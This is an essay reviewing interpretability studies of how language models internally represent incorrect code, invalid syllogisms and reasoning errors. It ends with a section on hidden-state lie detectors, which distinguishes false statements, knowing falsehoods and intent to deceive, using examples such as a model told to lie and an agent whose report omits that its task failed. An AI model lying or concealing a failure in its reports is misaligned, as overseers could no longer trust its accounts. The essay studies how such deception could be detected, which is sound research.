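Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a direction that separates correct from incorrect solutions to the same task. One of their tasks is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The incorrect solution runs without error but goes through the odd positions instead. CodeLlama 7B gave this solution a higher probability than the correct one.

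They built the direction as follows, using four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

1. Show the model a task with a correct solution, then the same task with an incorrect one. Record the last token's hidden state at every layer in both cases.
2. For each pair i, subtract one hidden state from the other to get a difference dᵢ. Then subtract the average difference d̄ from every dᵢ.
3. At each layer, find the direction along which the values of dᵢ − d̄ vary most. This is their first principal component. Choose its sign so that correct solutions usually score higher.
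4. Keep the layer that best separates correct from incorrect solutions on a second set of tasks.

In the final test, they gave the model four candidate solutions to each new task and chose the one that scored highest along the direction. One candidate was the benchmark's reference solution, and the other three were failed attempts by language models. The best accuracy for each model and benchmark ranged from 41% to 63%. Random choice scored 27.5% on BigCodeBench, whose tasks use real software libraries, and 30.6% on HumanEval, whose problems are short and self-contained. The direction also did better than string probability and than asking the model how confident it was.

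The direction was much less reliable when the pairs used to find it came from a different source than the test tasks. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a direction found from BigCodeBench pairs was 54.4% accurate on new BigCodeBench tasks, but one found from tasks that a language model had invented was only 12.2% accurate.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, then tried 576 combinations of method, prompt, token position, data and model. A difference-of-means direction generally beat the principal component. This is mathematically expected because the d̄ subtracted in step 2 is the difference-of-means direction. Step 2 therefore removes what the pairs have in common, unless the order of subtraction varies from pair to pair.

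No other choice was best everywhere. Averaging the hidden states over the whole solution worked best on BigCodeBench, with an accuracy of 71–77% across the four models, but using the last token was usually better on HumanEval.

### Isolating the fault

A reference solution and a failed attempt can differ in algorithm, length and style as well as correctness. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues expected pairs that differ in a single fault to give a cleaner direction. They made small edits to the reference solutions, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b` or `return x` to `return None`, and kept the edited programs that failed the benchmark's tests.

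They kept every edit syntactically valid and avoided obvious type errors, such as subtracting one piece of text from another. The contrast is therefore almost entirely between correct and incorrect code, with no errors that a parser would catch. But the most common edit on BigCodeBench was deleting a statement, which can remove a variable's definition, so some of the programs probably crash instead of returning a wrong result.

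The table gives averages over models, prompts and token positions. Guessing would score 50% on the pairs and 25% on the four candidates.

| Benchmark | Single-fault direction, new single-fault pairs | Single-fault direction, four candidates | Failed-attempt direction, four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 83.3% | 19.6% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval | 71.6% | 47.6% | 52.8% |

Isolating the fault didn't help on either benchmark. The new direction could be used to distinguish a program from a faulty copy of itself, but on BigCodeBench, using it to choose among independent solutions was less accurate than guessing. Selecting the layer on BigCodeBench's own candidates raised accuracy from 19.6% to 32.9%, so the choice of layer was part of the problem. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues conclude that recognising a faulty copy and judging an independent attempt are different properties.

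Another possible explanation is that a direction fitted to reference solutions and failed attempts scores well by favouring code that doesn't look model-written. The correct candidate is always the benchmark's reference solution, and the incorrect ones always come from language models. When Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues chose the most probable candidate on BigCodeBench, they found the correct one only 5–6% of the time, far below chance, presumably because models assign higher probability to model-written code.

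Single-fault pairs remove this clue, because both programs come from the reference solution. They may also introduce the opposite preference, because a fault usually makes code less probable. A direction fitted to these pairs may therefore favour more probable code, and on BigCodeBench the failed attempts are more probable. That would explain a score below chance. It also fits the HumanEval results, where choosing by string probability was correct 21–37% of the time, about the same as chance, and isolating the fault lowered the score by only 5 percentage points.

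One result counts against this explanation. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the faulty programs without changing their behaviour, and added these versions to the pairs. This should have restored some of the clue about authorship, but accuracy on BigCodeBench stayed at 19.0%.

Authorship also can't explain all of the original direction's success, because Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used it to choose among several solutions written by the same model. On BigCodeBench, their best ranking method solved 51.1% more tasks than the model's single direct answer. Choosing at random from the same solutions solved 32.5% more, so the direction improved on random choice by only about 14%. This is evidence for a real but modest signal of correctness.

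### An error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

The Ribeiro studies chose a contrast in advance. Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, so a feature's boundaries can give some idea of which errors a model groups together. The best-known example comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They worked at Anthropic on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model released that year. Their autoencoder computes the activity fᵢ of each feature from the hidden state x, and then rebuilds x from the active features:

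fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x ≈ c + Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ

Here wᵢ, bᵢ and c are learned values, and vᵢ is the direction of feature i. The three trained autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average.

To look for a feature that represents errors, the researchers wrote a Python function `add(left, right)` that returns `left + rihgt`. One feature became active at the misspelled name and stayed active almost continuously afterwards. It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not when "rihgt" appeared in English directions for a walk. They then looked at other code and at the training texts that activated the feature.

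| Text | Kind of failure | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| `left + rihgt` in three languages | Undefined name, which a parser does not catch | Active |
| "turn rihgt" in English prose | Misspelling | Inactive |
| Adding text to a whole number | Type error | Active |
| `1 / 0` | Well-formed expression that stops the program | Active |
| Asserting that `1 == 2` | False claim | Active |
| Repeating a message −1 times | Runs, but prints nothing | Active |

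The feature therefore groups ill-formed code with a false claim in code, but separates a misspelling in code from the same misspelling in prose. This grouping does not match the distinction between ill-formed and false text.

The English control tested only spelling. A false sentence in prose, such as "one equals two", would better test whether false claims in code and in English share a signal. The examples also leave out the clearest case of ill-formed code (a missing colon, which a parser would reject) and the clearest case of incorrect code (a function called `add` that subtracts).

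Most of the examples would produce an error message, so the feature might represent an expectation that one is about to appear. Repeating a message −1 times doesn't fit this as well, because Python skips the loop without an error message. Templeton and colleagues haven't shown that the feature covers every error in code, and they suspect that many features represent different kinds of error. A broad error feature could exist alongside narrower ones for syntax errors and wrong results.

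### Raising and suppressing the error feature

Templeton and colleagues then held the feature's activity at chosen values while the model ran. For a correct `add` function and the call `add(1, 2)`, they set it to three times its normal maximum, and the model produced a false error message stating that Python can't add two integers.

With the misspelled function, they set the activity to −5 times its maximum. The model then gave 3, which the function would have returned without the bug, instead of predicting the error about the undefined name. When they added `>>>`, which marks a new line of input in Python, the model rewrote the function with the correct spelling, though this effect depended on the exact prompt.

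The feature clearly influences what the model writes about errors. The first two effects also fit a feature that represents an upcoming error message, since raising it produces a message and suppressing it removes one. The corrected function is harder to explain this way. The negative setting also does more than turn the feature off. A feature's activity can't normally fall below zero, so −5 times the maximum pushes the hidden state into a range that ordinary text doesn't reach through this feature. These are all individual examples without success rates, so we can't tell how reliable the effects are.

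A different feature may help explain how a model could detect incorrect code. It was active on functions that perform addition, whatever their names. It activated on a function called `bar` when `bar` added its inputs, either directly or by calling another function, but not when `bar` multiplied them. Forcing the feature on for a function that multiplies made the model output 3 instead of 2 for the inputs 1 and 2.

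To notice that a function called `add` subtracts, a model would also have to compare what the function does with its name. Templeton and colleagues did not test whether the model makes this comparison.

### Do models represent errors as anomalies?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for features that predict whether a program will pass its tests. They gave Gemma 2 2B basic Python problems, each with three tests, and called a program incorrect if it failed any of them. They then chose the feature whose strength best indicated an incorrect program and the one whose strength best indicated a correct program.

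They measured both with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged programs that truly belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class that gets flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The feature for incorrect programs had an F1 of 0.821, compared with 0.504 for the correct-program feature. Tahimic and Cheng concluded that models develop "anomaly detectors rather than validity assessors", meaning that they represent errors as anomalies but have no matching representation of correct code.

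The difference in F1 does not support this conclusion, because F1 depends on how common each class is. The model solved 29.9% of the problems, so calling every program incorrect would give a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824, slightly higher than the feature's. The next table makes the same comparison for both features. Its approximate figures follow from the reported precision and recall, assuming the test problems had the same failure rate.

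| Feature predicts | F1 | F1 from always giving this label | Incorrect programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.821 | 0.824 | 98.5% | about 98% |
| Correct | 0.504 | 0.460 | about 62% | 82.8% |

The error feature flags nearly every program, correct or not. The feature for correct programs is more informative at its threshold, but neither feature is clearly better at ranking programs. Both have an AUC of about 0.6, only a little better than chance.

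The error feature's F1 rose to 0.986 when Tahimic and Cheng sampled the model's output more randomly, and they took this increase as a sign of robustness. But more random sampling also makes more programs fail. If 97% of the programs failed, calling all of them incorrect would give an F1 of 0.985.

The features also can't have detected anything unusual in the programs, because Tahimic and Cheng read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. The features could at most predict that the model would fail. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a stronger predictive signal in Qwen3-4B, which prompt length could not explain. Such a signal may reflect how difficult the problem is for the model rather than any particular fault in the code.

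To interpret the features, Tahimic and Cheng listed the output tokens that each one makes more likely. The list for the error feature contains "None" and "NONE", along with Polish, Arabic and Japanese tokens. They describe the feature as responding to foreign-language tokens and take this as evidence that it still mixes unrelated concepts. However, the Japanese token means "none", so it is related to the English ones.

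### Steering towards correct code

For steering, Tahimic and Cheng chose different features, based on how much more often each was active for one class than for the other. Adding the direction for correct code fixed 4.04% of the programs that had failed and broke 14.66% of those that had passed. At the model's normal success rate, that means about 28 repairs and 44 new failures per 1,000 problems. They suggest steering only when the error feature predicts a failure, but that feature flags nearly everything, so it can't guide that choice.

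Steering towards incorrect code was even less informative. It required a steering strength about ten times as large, and the model's output filled with repeated 8s. Steering with an unrelated feature at that strength also ruined the output, so the result doesn't show that the chosen direction has anything to do with errors.

In another experiment, they changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write to the direction for correct code. This broke 83.6% of the programs that had been correct, while the same change for an unrelated feature broke 19.0%. But the damaged output often consisted of comments or nothing at all. The direction seems necessary for writing code at all, which is different from telling correct code from incorrect code.

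The F1 scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) also need careful interpretation. Melo, Mamede and colleagues trained small classifiers on sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B to tell buggy Java functions from their repaired versions. Many of these bugs leave the code well-formed. For example, one function builds a database address with an unwanted slash at the end.

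The best F1 scores were 0.89 on a set of 90 real bugs, 0.76 on 488 real bugs and 0.67 on 162 artificial ones. Half of the functions in each set are buggy, so a classifier that called every function buggy would also score 0.67. The two higher scores are better evidence that the features carry information about bugs, but the 0.89 comes from a test set of only about 36 functions. Repairs can also change a function's length or style, and a classifier might detect those changes instead of the bug.

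### Code that doesn't run and code that fails its tests

*Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2025) labeled each program by whether Python could run it and whether it passed all its tests, then trained separate classifiers for the two labels on hidden states from six code models. These labels come close to the distinction between ill-formed and incorrect code, but they overlap because a program that can't run also fails its tests.

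The share of test-failing programs that don't run varies greatly between benchmarks. For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, it was 18% on HumanEval and 70% on DevEval, whose tasks come from larger software projects. On DevEval, a classifier that detected only whether a program runs would have an AUC of 0.85 at predicting test failures. To measure incorrectness alone, one would first have to remove the programs that don't run.

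Vu and colleagues tested whether their classifiers transfer between benchmarks, programming languages and models, but not whether a classifier trained on one label works on the other. Tahimic and Cheng used a single pass-or-fail label that mixes syntax errors, crashes and wrong results, so their results also don't establish whether models represent these failures differently.

### Syntax errors, type errors and wrong values in the same models

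*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. It studies tool calls, short pieces of code that a language model writes to use another program. Suppose a user asks for a three-day weather forecast. A call is ill-formed if it has a syntax error, such as an unclosed bracket, or a type error, such as giving the number of days as the text "three". A call that asks for five days is well-formed but incorrect, because it has the wrong value.

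They collected 750 calls from each of 18 models and trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of each call, leaving out the models that made the most mistakes. Most probes that separated correct calls from errors of any kind had an AUC above 0.80. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is, had an average AUC of 0.62 for models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for those with 70 billion. The probes also did better in larger models, and usually did best in the middle to late layers.

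To see whether different errors share a signal, Yeats and colleagues divided the errors into two groups, trained a probe on one group and tested it on the other. They did this in two ways:

- **First division:** wrong values, missing arguments and syntax errors, against type errors, unnecessary calls and invented names.
- **Second division:** syntax errors, type errors and missing arguments, against wrong values, unnecessary calls and invented names.

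Under the first division, many models had an AUC above 0.75 in both directions. We can learn little from this about whether models represent ill-formed code differently from incorrect code, because the division puts syntax errors and wrong values in the same group.

The second division is much closer to the right test. In xLAM-2-70B, 30 of the 34 errors in the first group are type errors, and 45 of the 47 in the second are wrong values. Yeats and colleagues report similar trends for this division, so a probe trained mostly on type errors also seems to detect wrong values. They take this transfer as evidence that the probes learn general features of correct tool calls.

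The mix of programming languages could produce some of this transfer. xLAM-2-70B made mistakes on 5–6% of the Python requests, but on 36% of the Java requests and 24% of the JavaScript requests. Java and JavaScript make up a fifth of the requests but account for 48 of the model's 81 errors. A probe that detected only whether a request used one of these two languages would have an AUC of about 0.72 for errors in general. If type errors and wrong values are both more common in these languages, such a probe would also transfer between the two kinds of error without detecting either.

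Programming language can't be the only signal, because probes for five models with 8 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.92–0.98 on a larger set of calls that were all in Python. Wrong values were slightly harder to detect in this set than errors in general. But these experiments didn't test whether probes trained on ill-formed calls can detect wrong values, which would be the most useful comparison.

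Syntax errors are also too rare in most of these models to study on their own; xLAM-2-70B made only three. A better test would insert syntax errors, type errors and wrong values into the same correct calls, in one language, then train a probe on each kind of error and compare how well it detects the other kinds with how well it detects its own. Even if the probes transferred well, the model could also have signals specific to each kind, so it would help to train another probe to tell the three apart.

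It is easier to measure what models do with faulty code than how they represent it. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) found that models repaired syntax and type errors in students' programs better than logical errors. This difference could arise without separate representations, since a single error signal could be weaker for logical errors. Logical errors may also be harder to repair once a model detects them.

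In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the rule that a program breaks. The programs all parse, but some divide by zero, for example, or use a variable before declaring it. The models often relied on what they had learned about ordinary code instead of the rules in the prompt, and did especially badly when those rules gave familiar symbols new meanings, such as using `+` for subtraction. Each valid program in the dataset has a matching version for every kind of violation, so researchers could use the same programs to test whether hidden states distinguish one broken rule from another.

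## Invalid arguments and false conclusions

Valid and invalid arguments can both have true or false conclusions. The four arguments below come from *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025). Every class they mention is assumed to have at least one member.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs; so some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats. |
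| Invalid | No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors; some labradors are not canines; so no dogs are canines. |

Every sentence in the table is grammatical. The invalid arguments break a rule only in the step from premises to conclusion, which we can show by keeping an argument's form and changing its terms. For example, "No dogs are cats; no birds are cats; so some dogs are birds" has the same form as the invalid argument with the believable conclusion, but its premises are true and its conclusion is false, so no sound rule of inference can permit that step. The argument that some dogs are cats is valid, and its conclusion is false only because its premises are false.

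An invalid step in an argument is harder to see than the agreement error in "the boy eat the sandwich". A reader has to compare whole sentences to find it, and may miss it if the conclusion is true. People often accept invalid arguments when they believe the conclusions, and language models make the same mistake.

### How much a believable conclusion misleads models

Bertolazzi and colleagues measured this tendency in ten instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Their 1,280 arguments cover all 64 pairs of premise forms, filled in with ten sets of related terms such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". About 42% of the arguments are valid, and half of the 1,280 have believable conclusions. They call these conclusions "plausible", meaning true in the real world, whereas in the studies of improbable and impossible events the word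 means likely to happen.

Their measure, the content effect, compares a model's accuracy A on the four kinds of argument:

CE = ½ [A(valid, believable) − A(valid, unbelievable) + A(invalid, unbelievable) − A(invalid, believable)]

The content effect ranges from −1 to 1. A model that calls an argument valid exactly when its conclusion is believable scores 1. A score of 0 means believability makes no difference on average, and a negative score means the model is more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion is unbelievable. A score of 0 doesn't imply good reasoning, because a model that calls every argument valid scores 0.

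The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 32B when it answers at once and when it first writes out its reasoning.

| Argument | Answers at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100% | 99% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, believable | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98% | 100% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.095 |

Across the ten models, the content effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 when they answered immediately and from −0.006 to 0.147 when they reasoned first. Even Qwen2.5 32B's immediate answers were right more than half the time when logic and belief conflicted, so these models have some grasp of validity.

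### The overlap between validity and truth

Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded a model's hidden state just before it answered "valid" or "invalid". They defined the validity direction as the difference between the mean hidden states for the two answers. They found a truth direction in the same way, by asking the model whether single statements such as "some dogs are cats" were true or false. In both cases, they grouped the hidden states by the model's answers, whether or not those answers were correct.

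The two directions were similar. In Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3 14B, their cosine similarity averaged about 0.5 to 0.64 in the late layers, where steering worked best. The validity direction was much less similar to control directions for harmless versus harmful requests and for broader versus narrower terms, with cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.13.

Steering a model along the truth direction also changed its judgements of validity, and vice versa. The researchers always steered against the model's original answer and counted how many answers flipped. In nine of the ten models, the truth direction flipped more than 75% of validity judgements in at least one layer, and the validity direction did the same to truth judgements. In the tenth, Qwen3 4B, about half flipped. The researchers don't report the same test with the harmlessness direction or a random one, so it is unclear how many answers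 would flip under equally strong steering in an unrelated direction.

These results suggest that the models' internal representations conflate validity with truth, but the method could produce some of the overlap. "Valid" and "true" are similar words, and the hidden states are taken just before the model outputs one of them, so the shared part may represent an upcoming positive answer. To check this, one could have the model answer with letters whose meanings change between prompts, or read the hidden state at the end of the argument, before any question.

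Grouping by the model's own answers adds another source of overlap. Given the accuracies above and the dataset's mix of labels, about 69% of the arguments that Qwen2.5 32B called valid had believable conclusions, compared with about 35% of those it called invalid. The difference between the two averages therefore contains some of the difference between believable and unbelievable conclusions. Grouping by the correct labels would have put equal numbers of believable and unbelievable conclusions in each group.

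This also complicates the evidence that overlap predicts how strongly content misleads a model. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the content effect was about 0.056 higher for each 0.1 increase in cosine similarity (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.101). But when believable conclusions mislead a model more, its validity direction will also contain more of believability, so some of the correlation is built in. Having models reason before answering greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity, so overlap can't fully explain the effect.

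The researchers then tried to separate validity from truth. They subtracted the average hidden state in the truth task from the average in the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the result while the model judged arguments. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5 32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3 14B.

In Qwen2.5 32B, accuracy barely changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%, but the model's mistakes depended much less on whether the conclusion was believable. The vector also contains everything else that differs between the two tasks, such as the presence of premises, so its success doesn't show that it isolates validity. The researchers chose the layer by how well the intervention worked there, which may have exaggerated the measured effect.

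A more direct test would be to apply the projection that Li and Kim used for grammar. Even with a cosine similarity of 0.64 between the two directions, removing the truth direction from the validity direction would leave 77% of the validity direction's length. If the remainder still separated valid from invalid arguments, the model would have a signal specific to validity in addition to the one shared with truth.

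On present evidence, invalidity overlaps with falsehood more than bad grammar does. Li and Kim's grammar probes worked almost as well on nonsense, whereas an unbelievable conclusion lowered Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy on valid arguments by 39 percentage points. The comparison is loose because the first result comes from probes and the second from a model's answers. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the overlap comes from training text, because most valid arguments that people write down have true premises, so a model sees few valid arguments for false conclusions. A model that used one signal for both validity and truth would then rarely make worse predictions as a result.

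### Wrong steps, wrong numbers and wrong answers

Mathematical reasoning can go wrong in similar ways. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct correctly worked out that 5 + 9 = 14. It then wrote 7 × 14 = 98, added 7 and gave the answer 105 instead of 147. The equation 7 × 14 = 98 is true, but the step isn't permitted because the addition inside the brackets comes first. If the model had instead written 5 + 9 = 15, it would have taken a permitted step but got a false result.

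The example comes from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025). *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) draws a related distinction between steps that are correct because outside evidence supports them and steps that follow from earlier ones. A probe for "reasoning errors" might detect a false result or an invalid step, or it might only predict that the final answer will be wrong.

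Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model's final answers to competition mathematics problems were wrong. The probes read the last token of the finished reasoning. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5 3B had an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.676 for string probability. The probes for four other models had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.85 on new problems.

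In a smaller sample, the hidden state at the end of the first step predicted the outcome almost as well as the hidden state at the end of the attempt, with AUCs of 0.787 and 0.800. A classifier that used only the first step's wording reached 0.590. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors and conceal them. But many attempts probably contain no error by the end of the first step, so the model would have nothing to detect yet. The probe may instead be picking up that the problem is hard for the model.

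They checked whether the probe was only detecting problem difficulty by comparing several attempts at the same problem. In Qwen2.5 3B, wrong attempts had an average error score of 0.48 and correct ones 0.28, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the scores. In Qwen2.5 14B, the averages were much closer, at 0.50 and 0.45. The probe was little help in choosing among attempts. When Qwen2.5 3B made 12 attempts at each problem, picking the one with the lowest error score gave the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% for picking at random and 75% for taking the most common answer. Much of the high AUC therefore seems to come from distinguishing hard problems from easy ones.

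### Can the error signal change the reasoning?

Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal" because they could not use it to improve the models' reasoning. Removing the probe's direction from the hidden states while the model wrote changed accuracy by −6 to +4 percentage points. Asking the model to try again when the probe predicted an error did not help. Blending in hidden states from a correct attempt reduced Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy from 65% to zero.

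The steering result is good evidence that this particular direction doesn't control the reasoning. The blending result is less informative, because hidden states from a different text could disrupt the model whether or not they carried an error signal. In one test, subtracting the error direction raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but those percentages are consistent with a test of only 15 problems, which would make the gain two more correct answers.

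Zhao and colleagues did correct a mistake by changing a single feature. In the example with the brackets, a feature associated with multiplication was very active when the model wrote 7 × 14. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They describe only two such repairs, which is little evidence of how often the method works. The result is also compatible with the failed interventions, because the feature seems to have caused a premature multiplication and nothing suggests that it represented the multiplication as an error.

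### Looking for the step that went wrong

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, distinguished several ways of reaching a wrong answer. They had Qwen3 4B and 8B attempt about 36,000 hard mathematics problems at least four times each. They then restarted the model from various points in each failed attempt, usually eight times per point, and counted how often it still reached the right answer.

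They also trained a probe, a small transformer that processes the steps in order, to predict from the hidden states of two layers whether the final answer was right. Its AUC was 0.81 for both models, only slightly better than the 0.77–0.78 of a classifier that used features of the text, such as its length and how often it mentions checking. The table shows how often the probe missed each kind of failure in Qwen3 8B by giving the wrong answer at least a 50% chance of being right.

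| Kind of failure | Share of wrong answers | Missed by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts almost never succeed, even from the beginning | 53% | 80% |
| Restarts can succeed until a certain step, but almost never after it | 38% | 81% |
| Restarts can still succeed at the end | 9% | 47% |

This probe missed most of the attempts that a single step ruined, though a detector of bad steps should do well on them. The misses may be due more to how the probe was trained than to the hidden states. A second probe, trained partly on how often restarts succeed, scored the attempts in the middle row lower than those in the last row, reversing the first probe's order.

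Subhnil and colleagues also trained probes to find the step that ruined an attempt. In Qwen3 4B, the probe came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through. In Qwen3 8B, a different probe scored 43% and the rule 50%. The hidden states may still contain the information. A few restarts per point give only a rough idea of where an attempt became hopeless, and because of a misalignment, the probes often read a hidden state from before the end of the step. Averaging five of the 4B probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two versions, so they may have picked up a little more than length.

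Even a perfect probe for this target would not reliably detect invalid steps. A valid but unhelpful step can leave a model unable to reach the right answer, and an invalid argument that happens to reach the right answer counts as a success.

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, used labels for individual steps, which are closer to what a test of validity needs. On ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with the first error marked, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.678 and their own detector, a small network that reads the whole sequence of steps, had 0.750. On PRM800K, where people labelled each step, the figures were 0.913 and 0.998. But Alvarez and Baheri count every step after the first error as wrong, so later steps are more often wrong and a detector can improve its AUC by using position alone. On ProcessBench, their detector found the first error in 34% of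 cases, compared with 46% for a method based on the uncertainty of the model's predictions. When they left one dataset out of training, the detector's AUC on it was only 0.51–0.63.

Zhao and colleagues also labelled individual steps, but they analysed how the model computed each one. They replaced part of every layer with a transcoder, a network that learns to do the same computation with a few active features. They traced which features influenced the output and trained a classifier on summaries of that trace. The classifier's AUC was 0.92 on arithmetic, 0.76 on Boolean logic and 0.70 on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. A linear probe on each step's average hidden state scored only 0.53–0.56.

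Their classifiers transferred poorly between tasks. On the word problems, the classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUC of 0.57, and the one trained on Boolean logic had 0.44, though the latter did better on arithmetic, at 0.70. This is evidence against a single strong signal for all reasoning errors, at least in the features of the computation they measured. But the tasks differ in much more than the kind of error, and within each task the label "incorrect" covers both false results and forbidden steps. None of these four studies trains a probe on one of these faults and tests it on the other.

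### Formal proofs as a test case

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language, and it can distinguish these faults automatically. In Lean, one of the most widely used proof assistants, each statement is a type and a proof of it is an expression of that type (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026). An invalid proof is therefore ill-formed in a strict sense, because the expression has the wrong type.

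That study uses as an example the small theorem that if a = b, then b = a. In Lean, the assumption is `h : a = b`, the goal is `b = a`, and the proof is `exact h.symm`, which reverses the equation. Small changes to this example produce different faults.

| Change | Fault | Lean's response |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a closing bracket from the statement | Doesn't parse | Rejects the text |
| Write `exact g.symm` | Refers to something that doesn't exist | Parses the step, then rejects it |
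| Write `exact h` | Proves `a = b`, not `b = a` | Parses the step, then rejects it |
| Change the goal to `b = a + 1` and the proof to `sorry` | The statement is false | Accepts the statement with a warning |

The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, which lets Lean confirm that a statement is well-formed before anyone knows whether it is true. Without `sorry`, every false statement would come with a failed proof, because Lean accepts no complete proof of a false statement. Lean also checks individual steps, and according to *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), a step that produces no error is sound even if the proof later fails.

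The labels still need some interpretation. *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* (2025) calls a type mismatch a "fundamental syntactic error", but the mismatch in `exact h` is also a gap in the logic. Models make errors similar to those in the table. *MathAdv* (2026) found that failed proofs often use lemmas that don't exist, or valid Lean commands that can't establish the claim.

No published study appears to test whether hidden states separate these faults. *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving* (2025) addresses a different question, steering models with a direction taken from informal reasoning. The closest work is probably *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on 4.84 million labelled programs to predict Lean's verdicts and error messages. A combination of two models predicted the verdict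 correctly for 87.8% of 68,932 new proofs.

The predicted messages and proof states matched Lean's much better for valid proofs (F1 score 0.97) than for invalid ones (0.62), so the models may often recognise that a proof fails without identifying how. But Milikic and colleagues trained the models on Lean's verdicts, so the results show what a model can learn about Lean's errors rather than what an ordinary model's hidden states already contain.

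An experiment on hidden states could work as follows:

1. Take several thousand short theorems with correct proofs, from different areas of mathematics, and make each change in the table to every one. Also replace the proof of each true statement with `sorry`, so that the placeholder doesn't give away which statements are false.
2. Have Lean confirm each fault. For the false statements, have it check a proof that they are false, because a failure to find a proof of the original shows nothing.
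3. Give the texts to a model that can write Lean, and read its hidden states at the end of each text, before any question or error message.
4. Train a probe on each fault against the matching correct text. Test it on the other faults, and on the same fault in areas of mathematics left out of training.
5. Compare the results with string probability and with a classifier that sees only the wording.

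The method in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) could be a good source of matched statements. It fills one formal template per problem with different candidate answers, so a true and a false statement can differ in a single number.

If a model represents only whether Lean will reject a text, probes should transfer among the first three faults but not to false statements. If it represents a general signal that something is wrong, they should transfer among all four. If models confuse validity with truth in formal proofs, as they seem to in syllogisms, a probe trained on failed steps such as `exact h` should detect false statements better than one trained on missing brackets.

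## What the evidence means for detectors of lies and errors

A lie detector based on hidden states is usually a probe like those described so far that flags any output scoring above a threshold. How useful the flags are depends on what the score measures, and researchers use the term "lie detection" for several targets.

### False statements, knowing falsehoods and intent to deceive

A detector could look for statements that are false or for statements that the model represents as false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call the second kind "knowing falsehoods". They count a model as believing a statement if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it when nothing pushes it to do otherwise, or if the model had to learn it to do well in training. A knowing falsehood can still be a true statement. For example, a model that had learned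 that Sydney is the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra" when told to lie.

Intent to deceive is a separate property, because it doesn't require a false statement. For example, an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) can accurately list what it did but leave out that the task failed.

| Output | False? | Does the model represent it as false? | Intent to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
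| A model repeats a wrong date that it learned in training | Yes | No | No |
| A model that has learned "Sydney" is told to lie and answers "Canberra" | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent's accurate report leaves out a failure | No | No | Possibly |
| A model told to play a flat-earther states that the Earth is flat | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| "Paris is the capitl of Frznce", from a model that knows the fact | No | No | No |

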